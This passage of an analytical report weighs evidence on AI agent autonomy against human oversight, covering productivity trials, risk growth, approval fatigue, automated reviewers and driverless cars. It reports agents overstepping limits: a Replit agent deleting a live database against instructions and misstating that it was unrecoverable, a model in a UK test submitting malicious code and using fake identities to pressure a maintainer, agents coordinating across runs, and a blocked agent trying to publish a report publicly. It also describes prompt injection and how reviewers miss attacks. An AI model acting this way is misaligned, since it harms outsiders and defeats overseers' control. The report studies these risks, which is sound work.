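The simplest interpretation is that most of the gain comes from a project's first AI tool and that autonomy adds little afterwards, though 117 projects are too few to establish this. The standard error implies a range from about 14% fewer commits to 23% more, which includes no gain as well as the 14% increase in the GitHub study. The projects with AI editors were also more popular and active, so their maintainers may have had less capacity to review many new proposals. Some of those editors already had agents built in, which makes the comparison less clear. Complexity in these projects was already rising two months before the first change by an agent appeared, so agents cannot be responsible for all of the increase.

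### Why randomised trials have become difficult

Random assignment would remove most of these problems. In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The result was an important warning against relying on people's own estimates, but it is now out of date as a measure of AI's effect because the tools have changed so much.

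METR (2026) tried to update the first trial with a second one, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Participants listed the tasks they planned to do, and researchers randomly selected which ones they could do with AI. Among programmers from the first trial, tasks with AI took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, they took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

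METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take twenty without it. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a programmer's tasks and 90% on the other half. If she submits only the first kind, the trial will measure a saving of 10%, when the true average is 50%.

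Autonomy also made it hard for programmers to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while an agent ran. If an agent runs for an hour and needs ten minutes of attention, the task took either an hour or ten minutes, depending on what the trial counts. METR thinks that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The trial also compared work done with AI to work done without it, so even a precise result would not have isolated the effect of autonomy.

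In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared levels of autonomy directly. They gave regular users of a coding assistant a more autonomous agent and watched how they worked. The agent reduced the effort tasks required and helped users complete some they might not have managed otherwise. But users did not always understand what it was doing, which could make its work harder to check.

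### Research tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI measures autonomy more directly, by counting how often its agents finish a task without help. *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that they completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The rate depended heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring mostly means looking for known signs of trouble, whereas inference code has to work correctly and quickly within a large existing system.

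How much time an agent saves at a given success rate depends on how long it takes to check its work. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and she has to do all of it herself if the agent fails. If she can check the agent's work in 20 minutes, a 46% success rate saves her about 63 minutes per task on average. At 79% she saves about two hours, and at 25% she saves 25 minutes. If the check takes an hour, she still saves 23 minutes per task at 46%, but at 25% she loses 15 minutes. An agent that averages 46% across many kinds of task may therefore be well worth using for some of them but not for others.

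The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. The rates will rise if researchers learn which tasks suit agents, even if the agents stay the same, and may fall if researchers hand over harder tasks, even if the agents improve.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention over a six-month period. OpenAI also reported that experiments per active researcher reached a record in August and rose along with the use of Codex. But the company had much more computing power by then, which would have allowed more experiments in any case. A lab that runs twice as many experiments also may not learn twice as much.

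### Outside programming

Hardly anyone has measured what autonomy adds in other kinds of work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) appears to do so, since it separates "agentic" from "non-agentic" tasks. Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to complete professional tasks with one of 13 AI models or with none. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work, so earnings per minute measured how fast they worked. AI raised earnings by $0.83 a minute on non-agentic tasks, such as interpreting results or writing a report, against an average of $0.69 a minute without AI. On agentic tasks, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it to someone, the gain was $0.18 a minute and not statistically significant.

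However, "agentic" here describes the task, not the AI. Participants used ordinary chatbots with few tools, so they still had to build the spreadsheet and send the email themselves. The experiment therefore shows that assistive AI helps much less when a job consists of many actions. An AI system that could carry out those actions might save far more time, but Merali did not test one.

In the same study, models trained with more computing power produced better work when they did the tasks alone, but people produced work of about the same quality whichever model they used. Merali concludes that people limit what they get from a better model because they stop improving the work once it seems good enough. The pay scheme may have encouraged this, since any grade of five or more out of seven earned the full bonus.

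In medicine, the best trials concern AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, reviews them as agentic AI, but they are assistive, since a doctor has to check each draft. In a randomised trial with 238 doctors, one scribe cut the time spent on notes by 9.5%, and another had no significant effect. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits. Before-and-after studies of other groups found savings of less than a minute per note or patient, although Microsoft had advertised five minutes per consultation for its product. In one of these groups, doctors also spent more time on records after hours, so some of the work had only moved to the evening.

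## Which risks grow with autonomy?

Autonomy can make an AI system more dangerous even if the system makes no more mistakes than before, because people have fewer chances to catch them. In May 2026, cyber security agencies from five countries, including CISA and the NSA in the United States, published joint guidance called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It covers five groups of risk: agents with too many permissions, insecure design, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread between connected agents, and actions that nobody can trace to a cause. The agencies illustrate each group with an invented scenario rather than a real case. To see what autonomy contributes, it helps to ask whether each danger grows when an agent runs longer, has more access, takes actions that are harder to undo or runs as more copies.

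### Errors that last longer

Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, and later steps build on each mistake. In a run of 100 steps, it makes one mistake on average, however often a programmer checks its work. If she checks after every ten steps and catches every error, the average error affects 4.5 later steps before she finds it. If she checks only at the end, it affects 49.5, so she has eleven times as many later steps to redo.

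This risk grows the longer an agent runs between checks. It is smaller when the agent can notice its own mistakes, for example when a coding agent's repair fails a test. Wrong intermediate results that look normal increase the risk, as does having agents pass results to one another. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, some agents produce made-up output and the agents that receive it accept it as true. The agencies add that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that their logs are often so long and repetitive that important events are hard to find.

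### Access and actions that nobody can undo

Errors can do more damage when an agent has wider access. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, so he lost time but not the records. Only Lemkin's instruction protected the database, because the agent still had permission to delete it. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

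An Australian case from August 2026 involved a much smaller loss, but the agent could not reverse it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put that person back. This was a small externality, because the loss fell on someone who had not asked the assistant for anything. The booking system evidently accepted changes that no customer should be able to make, and the assistant did not have to ask its user before making them.

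Checking an action afterwards may be almost as good as approving it beforehand if people can undo it. But once an agent has emailed customers' card details to a stranger, the company can find out what it has lost but can't undo the leak. Irreversible actions therefore raise the risk even when a single agent runs for a few seconds.

### Outsiders who take control

Many agents read text written by strangers, such as emails, web pages and comments on code. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that text, hoping the agent will follow them. The guidance gives the example of a phishing email that leads an agent monitoring a mailbox to download malware.

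An attacker can also exploit an agent that has more permissions than the person instructing it, which security specialists call the "confused deputy" problem. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs show only a trusted agent's actions, which delays discovery. In another scenario, an employee outside the IT department asks an agent that installs security updates to "clean up" the firewall logs too. The agent deletes them because its permissions allow it, regardless of who asks.

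This risk rises mostly with access, because an attacker gains whatever powers the agent has. It also rises with running time, since an agent that works for longer usually reads more outside text, and with the number of copies, because the same hidden message may work on every copy that reads it.

### Agents that pursue a task too far

Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it want. An agent with time and access has many more ways to act on such a difference than an assistive system does. A test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, provided a well-documented example in July 2026.

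AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations unconnected to the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

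In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI (2026) later confirmed that the incident caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe.

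Several limits were missing besides the filters. AISI had no fine control over what the agents could reach on the internet, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. The activity began on 25 July. A general security alert revealed it on 28 July, and staff then stopped the runs within about an hour.

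AISI concluded that the agent deceived people to complete its task. A system with no grand aim of its own can therefore be dangerously misaligned if it gives too little weight to the limits on how it should do a job. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the agent. They recreated the situation in a simulation and edited the summary that the model used to keep track of its earlier work. Even after 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When they added a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The written prohibition, like Lemkin's instruction to the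 Replit agent, was much less reliable than withholding the permission it needed to attack would have been.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same type. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in at most 1% of runs. Since all eight had similar tasks and freedom to act, most of the variation must come from differences between the models.

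The low rates are hard to interpret because the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect an alignment test, and they may behave well only when they suspect one. The high rate for GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem. In 89% of runs, its reasoning stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might have acted differently against targets it believed were real.

When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its written reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, rather than the harm the attack would do. This suggests that the risk from a misaligned agent rises with access, which removes such obstacles, and with running time, which gives the agent longer to find a way around them.

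AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites similar cases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in which AI systems carried out unsanctioned cyber activity when they had been told only to complete a security test. OpenAI has described its own case, which involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### Many copies with the same flaw

A thousand clerks will usually make different mistakes, but a thousand copies of one model may all make the same one. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of a serious error on a given day. The average is one error a day whether or not the copies fail independently. If they do, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in a million. If they fail only when an unusual event triggers a shared flaw, all thousand fail together on about one day in a thousand, and none fail on the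 other days.

Because copies share flaws, running more of them makes the worst case larger even where the average error rate stays the same. A company can cope with one wrong refund at a time, but a thousand at once may exceed its cash or its capacity to correct them. The advantage of a shared flaw is that a developer who finds it can fix every copy at the same time.

Copies can also influence one another. During the AISI test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. The testers had set up separate runs, but agents in different runs could still share information over the open internet.

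### People who can no longer take over

Human oversight depends on people who know the work well enough to notice a mistake and finish the job themselves. They may lose that skill if an agent does the work for them, and new staff may never acquire it. This risk grows over months or years of use rather than with the length of any one run. It also grows with the number of copies of the agent, because fewer people practise the work when agents do more of it.

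The recent incidents provide little direct evidence of such a loss, but they show what people would lose. In the AISI case, a maintainer who could still judge a stranger's code rejected it, and a member of the public who distrusted the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an older example from the Cold War, when American warning computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. People found the error by checking the warning against other systems, which they could do only because they knew how to read those systems.

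### Why incidents do not give a rate of harm

Ideally, a comparison of autonomy levels would use the rate at which agents cause harm at each level. Published incidents can't provide that rate, partly because nobody knows the total number of runs. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) began with about 141,000 records of security tests and found three in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real system, or one in 47,000. The company later searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found four such incidents in all, or one in 120 million.

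These rates differ by a factor of about ten million, but they aren't directly comparable as measures of safety. AISI gave its agents hard security problems and an open internet connection, and it also counted less serious actions. Anthropic's widest search included training runs and many tests unrelated to security, and its first scan flagged only 9.2 million of the records for closer review.

The number of incidents is also uncertain. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth one because it excluded a set of records that were later found to involve internet access too. Few companies search their records on a similar scale, and a firm whose agent corrupts its own files has little reason to announce it. The gym case became public because a news organisation reported it.

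Deployers also choose where to allow autonomy. If they allow it mainly for safe tasks, highly autonomous agents will appear safer than they would be on riskier ones. Security testers create the opposite bias when they combine autonomy with difficult targets and disabled safeguards. Anthropic's scores of the risk and autonomy of its customers' agents don't solve this problem, because the risk scores are Claude's ratings of how risky an action appeared, not records of what happened afterwards.

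The absence of harm in AISI's 122 runs is weak evidence of safety. If the runs had been independent and each had a 2.4% chance of causing harm, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused what others had left behind, so the uncertainty is greater.

### Does risk follow autonomy or access?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people increase with each step of autonomy. Their scale is based on how much of a program's course the AI model determines:

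| Level | What the model determines |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

From research, product marketing, industry surveys and news about agents, they drew a list of 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They considered how each value would fare at higher levels of autonomy. They concluded that more autonomy increases the risk for nine of the values, and expected it to bring both benefits and risks for the other five, including efficiency. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy.

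The review identifies plausible ways for harm to grow with autonomy, but it did not measure harm at any level, so it can't show how steeply risk rises or whether every increase in autonomy adds to it. The rise is doubtful for at least one value. Mitchell and colleagues mark the risks of humanlike behaviour as increasing with autonomy, but also write that these risks are present at every level.

Many of their reasons concern access rather than autonomy. They warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it, and that one with access to phone conversations and social media could publish intimate details. They also argue that developers can contain agents at the first four levels by controlling what code they can use, for instance by blocking contact with third parties. An agent that writes its own code could get past such controls, but it can damage very little if it runs on a computer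 with no network connection and no valuable data. It would still be at the top of their scale, above a multi-step agent that can spend a company's money.

Elsewhere the paper defines full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". This avoids the problem of the isolated computer, but it makes the conclusion nearly true by definition, because those constraints are what keep people safe.

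Anthropic's four incidents nearly isolate the effect of access. The evaluators meant to give Claude no more freedom than in an ordinary test. They told it that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. As a result, attacks that would have been harmless in a sealed simulation reached other organisations' systems.

Autonomy still matters, because autonomy and the damage an error can do multiply each other's effects on risk. By the break-even rule for checks, dropping the same check adds a hundred times as much expected loss if an error can do $5,000 of damage as if it can do $50. If the model attempted ten times as many harmful actions, the added loss would also be ten times as large.

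The official advice largely reflects this. The guidance warns that autonomy amplifies the effects of other flaws, but it treats an agent's permissions as what directly determines the risk. CISA's announcement (2026) even describes limiting autonomy as not granting broad access. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and to increase access and autonomy in stages. They recommend human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and they want people, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

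However, a deployer can't always keep an agent's access fixed while giving it more autonomy. In the AISI test, agents used their internet connection to create accounts and identities that nobody had given them. A capable agent that runs for long enough may therefore widen its own access, which supports part of Mitchell and colleagues' argument. But none of the agents tried to break out of the isolated environment that separated them from AISI's own systems, and they reached outsiders through a connection the testers had deliberately left open. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

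## Does human approval make AI systems safer?

Human approval makes an AI system safer only if the person notices and refuses bad actions. The break-even rule for checks depends on *c*, the share of errors that the check catches, and a company can't raise *c* just by requiring approval. Decades before AI agents existed, researchers measured how well people supervise machines in factories and cockpits, and much of what they found was discouraging.

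### Why watching a machine is hard

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that engineers may automate an industrial plant because they consider its operator unreliable, yet they leave her the tasks they could not automate. She then has to watch the computer and take over when it fails, and automation makes her worse at both.

Monitoring an automated system is hard because so little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a quiet display for more than about half an hour. Having operators write down the readings may not help, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer has worked well for months, operators also have good reason to expect that it is working now. Psychologists call the resulting lack of checking automation complacency. More reliable machines can make it worse,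 because an agent that makes one mistake in 20 actions regularly reminds its reviewer to pay attention, while the reviewer of an agent that makes one in 2,000 may go for weeks without seeing any.

Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator moves the plant to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. An operator who takes over also starts without a clear picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but operators can't prepare this way for a sudden failure. Bainbridge feared that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand.

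Even an alert and skilled operator may be unable to judge the computer's decisions. If engineers installed the computer because it decides better than she does, she has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because she has no good basis for choosing which decisions to reject.

### Ordinary days and breakdowns

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on the degree of automation (DOA). For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, then calculated how far the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to +1 (identical). More automation tended to go with better performance while the automation worked (an average of +0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task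 by hand (−0.34). This pattern is called the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees have farther to fall.

The trade-off was strongest when machines went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that included this change, the averages were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. This suggests that people who still choose the actions are better prepared to take over. However, only two of the six experiments included a complete breakdown, so the −0.90 figure is unreliable.

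Most of the 18 experiments also used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The trade-off is therefore reasonably well supported for novices in simplified tasks, but it is still uncertain how far it applies to experts.

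Approving an AI agent's actions is easier than taking over from it. The approver only has to recognise a bad action, and she can avoid the time pressure of an emergency because the agent usually waits for her answer. But she still has to pay attention and know enough to judge the action.

### When a person has the final say

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI system did separately and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI system's input, much as an approver does.

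On average, people and AI systems together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. When people were better at the task than the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI system was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54.

In one set of experiments, adding human judgment to an AI system lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the system alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the system alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the system.

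The results also varied by type of task. Human-AI combinations did 0.27 standard deviations worse in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. They did 0.19 better in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, but this difference was not statistically significant. Creative tasks may suit combinations because the AI system can fill in routine parts around a person's idea.

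Those experiments mostly predate generative AI, but newer ones show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI systems outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Where researchers had also tested the AI system alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. Results were better when people and AI systems handled different parts of the work. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for this analysis, with only limited checks by people, so individual figures may change. The agreement with the earlier result is still informative because the two analyses share almost no studies.

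If AI systems keep improving, giving people the final say will lower average performance in more and more tasks. But lower average performance does not always mean greater risk. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. Of these, 49 cost $100 each and one costs $100,000, for a total of $104,900. A reviewer stops the expensive error but also overrules 30 correct decisions, at a cost of $100 each. Accuracy falls from 95% to about 92%, but losses fall to $7,900. Most of the pooled experiments could not detect a benefit like this because they measured ordinary accuracy or quality. The case for human approval therefore depends on whether people catch the rare, serious errors.

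### How carefully people read permission requests

Some of the best evidence on whether human approval makes AI systems safer comes from coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes reviewing an agent's code from approving its actions, whose effects may never appear in the code. For example, an agent repairing a tax calculation might also copy a customer list to a public website. The repaired code would look the same either way, so someone who reviewed only the code would miss the leak.

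Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to take individual actions, but Anthropic found that they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A plan is easier to understand than a command and comes up less often, which may be why people examine it more closely. They may also reject plans over matters of taste, which rarely arise with a single command.

A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer has an even higher rate, approving about 99% of the actions that reach it, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The important test is whether the few refusals fall on the dangerous actions.

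Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is strong evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing too many. If *c* is 13.6% instead of 70%, the $10 check in the earlier example pays for itself only if an error costs at least about $3,700, up from $714.

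Anthropic published this result when it announced that automated review would become the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not destroy anything of their own, and people may well be more careful with their employer's live database. But separate research supports the result. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage by a coding agent. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

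Fatigue also leads people to turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file could contain any instructions.

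Many people who keep approval prompts on have made large exceptions to them. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that allowed any command or had much the same effect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options silently widen what the agent may do. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may come from habit or a need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust.

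Human review of finished code is also inconsistent. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) found that 44.3% of merged changes written by agents had no human reviewer on GitHub. The sample was only 230 changes, all from public projects, and the person who ran the agent may have read the code without leaving a record.

### Replacing the approver with a second AI system

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code's automated reviewer first applies a quick filter, then examines anything suspicious more carefully. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

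In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It missed 116, and people caught six of those, or about 5%. Requiring both the reviewer and a person to approve each command would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The small gain from adding human approval is directly relevant to Monperrus's disagreement with Catalini and colleagues.

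The reviewer did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and an early version missed 17% of them. In the cases it missed, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed change had not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic acknowledges that the reviewer is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully.

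The same version wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer catches 83% of those, it will correctly block 83 out of every 100,000 actions and wrongly block about 400. A person who received that many false alarms would probably start to ignore them. False alarms are much less of a problem for an agent, which can usually find another way to proceed.

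Developers can also improve an automated reviewer for all its users at once, which they cannot do with human attention. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code's reviewer with artificial attacks. After Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the systems it was protecting, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

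The choice of agent can matter more than whether it has a reviewer. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test several agents against prompt injection. Automated review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 6%. Attacks on Anthropic's newest models succeeded 0.09% of the time without a reviewer, and none succeeded with one.

Developers who have switched from manual approval to automated review mostly describe the change as a relief. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer says he uses auto mode for all his coding and runs three or four sessions at once. He goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews other people's code for him. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tempted to bypass the checks entirely to avoid constant approval prompts. Anthropic chose these customers, so they may not be typical. Anthropic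 still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Cars with and without a driver

Driving offers much better data on harm, because police record crashes and there is a good estimate of how far people drive. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Its crash rates per million miles were far below those of human drivers:

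| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it toward the areas where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. Waymo counts every crash involving one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

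Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate upward for crashes with any injury, because an estimated 32% of these are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The figure for serious injuries isn't corrected this way, but it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the human benchmark. Allowing for chance, the true reduction in serious-injury crashes could be from about 85% to 99%.

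The company publishes these figures itself, but other researchers can check them against the crash reports it must file with the federal government. An earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and neither data set includes much driving in snow. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would compare better.

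This is strong evidence that a machine acting alone can be safer than a person doing the same job. But the comparison is with people driving by hand, so it doesn't rule out that an attentive supervisor on board would make a Waymo car safer still. The history of Waymo's former rival Cruise shows that removing the driver isn't safe in itself. Waymo first had to build a system good enough for particular cities.

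Partially automated driving is closer to human oversight of an AI agent, because the car steers and controls its speed while the driver has to watch the road and take over if something goes wrong. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the evidence on attention as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on, but others did not. Crash rates are hard to compare fairly because drivers choose when to switch the system on and may do so mostly on easy roads. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that a half-attentive driver makes partial automation more dangerous than either ordinary driving or a well-tested driverless car.

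### Matching oversight to the task

Approval works best for a few important decisions that a person can understand and has time to consider. A programmer is likely to pay more attention when approving one plan for moving a database than when approving each of the 200 commands that carry it out. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which would help people decide which actions to check most carefully.

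Experienced Claude Code users seem to favour monitoring an agent and interrupting it when necessary. This suits mistakes that develop slowly, such as taking the wrong approach to a repair, but is much less useful against a single command that deletes a database within a second. Even longer tasks are hard to follow, because coding agents produce text six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads, according to Long and colleagues. When they gave 16 developers a dashboard showing which agents needed attention, the developers completed tasks 63% faster but did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

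Limits on access work even when nobody is paying attention. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex works inside a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and the internet, and that an automated reviewer handles only requests to go beyond those limits. The restrictions therefore stay in place between requests. But they have to be set up correctly, and Anthropic notes that each new capability needs further configuration.

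Refusing a single action gives less protection than limiting an agent's access, because the agent may find another way to the same end. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, it tried to publish the report on a public website instead. An automated reviewer stopped it, but Claude could not have tried this without access to public websites.

If people can undo an action, they only have to notice harm afterwards, rather than predict it. Claude Code's reviewer lets the agent edit files within its project freely, since programmers can inspect and reverse those changes. Irreversible actions still need limits or approval beforehand.

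Removing the human reviewer is most likely to lower risk where the AI system performs better than the reviewer, the work is fast and repetitive, and a long record shows how often serious errors occur. Waymo's city driving now meets these conditions. Removing the reviewer is most likely to raise risk where the reviewer knows something the system doesn't, such as whether a customer really agreed to a payment, and has time to use that knowledge. A deployer can test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones, as Anthropic did, though Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a machine if it appears to fail too often.

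Some failures happen too fast for a person to intervene. Bainbridge argued that a plant that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

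## How much growth would limits on autonomy cost, and how much risk would justify them?

Nobody has measured how much limits on autonomy would reduce growth across a whole economy. The available measurements cover only tasks, firms and software projects, so economists estimate larger effects using models based on stated assumptions. They use some models to compare an economy where AI only gives advice with one where it also does the work, and others to calculate how much risk of catastrophe would outweigh the extra growth.

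### One team, with and without AI

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models an economy in which people differ in how much they know, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone at 0.5 can solve half the problems that come up at work, and someone at 0.95 can solve all but the hardest 5%. Each person has one unit of time, which is enough to try one problem. Solving it produces one unit of output, and failing produces nothing.

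People can work alone, or a firm can organise them into workers, who try the problems first, and a solver, who helps when they get stuck. Each request for help takes a share *h* of the solver's time, even if the solver doesn't know the answer either. A worker with knowledge *z* gets stuck on a share 1 − z of problems, so one solver can support this many workers:

n = 1 / (h·(1 − z))

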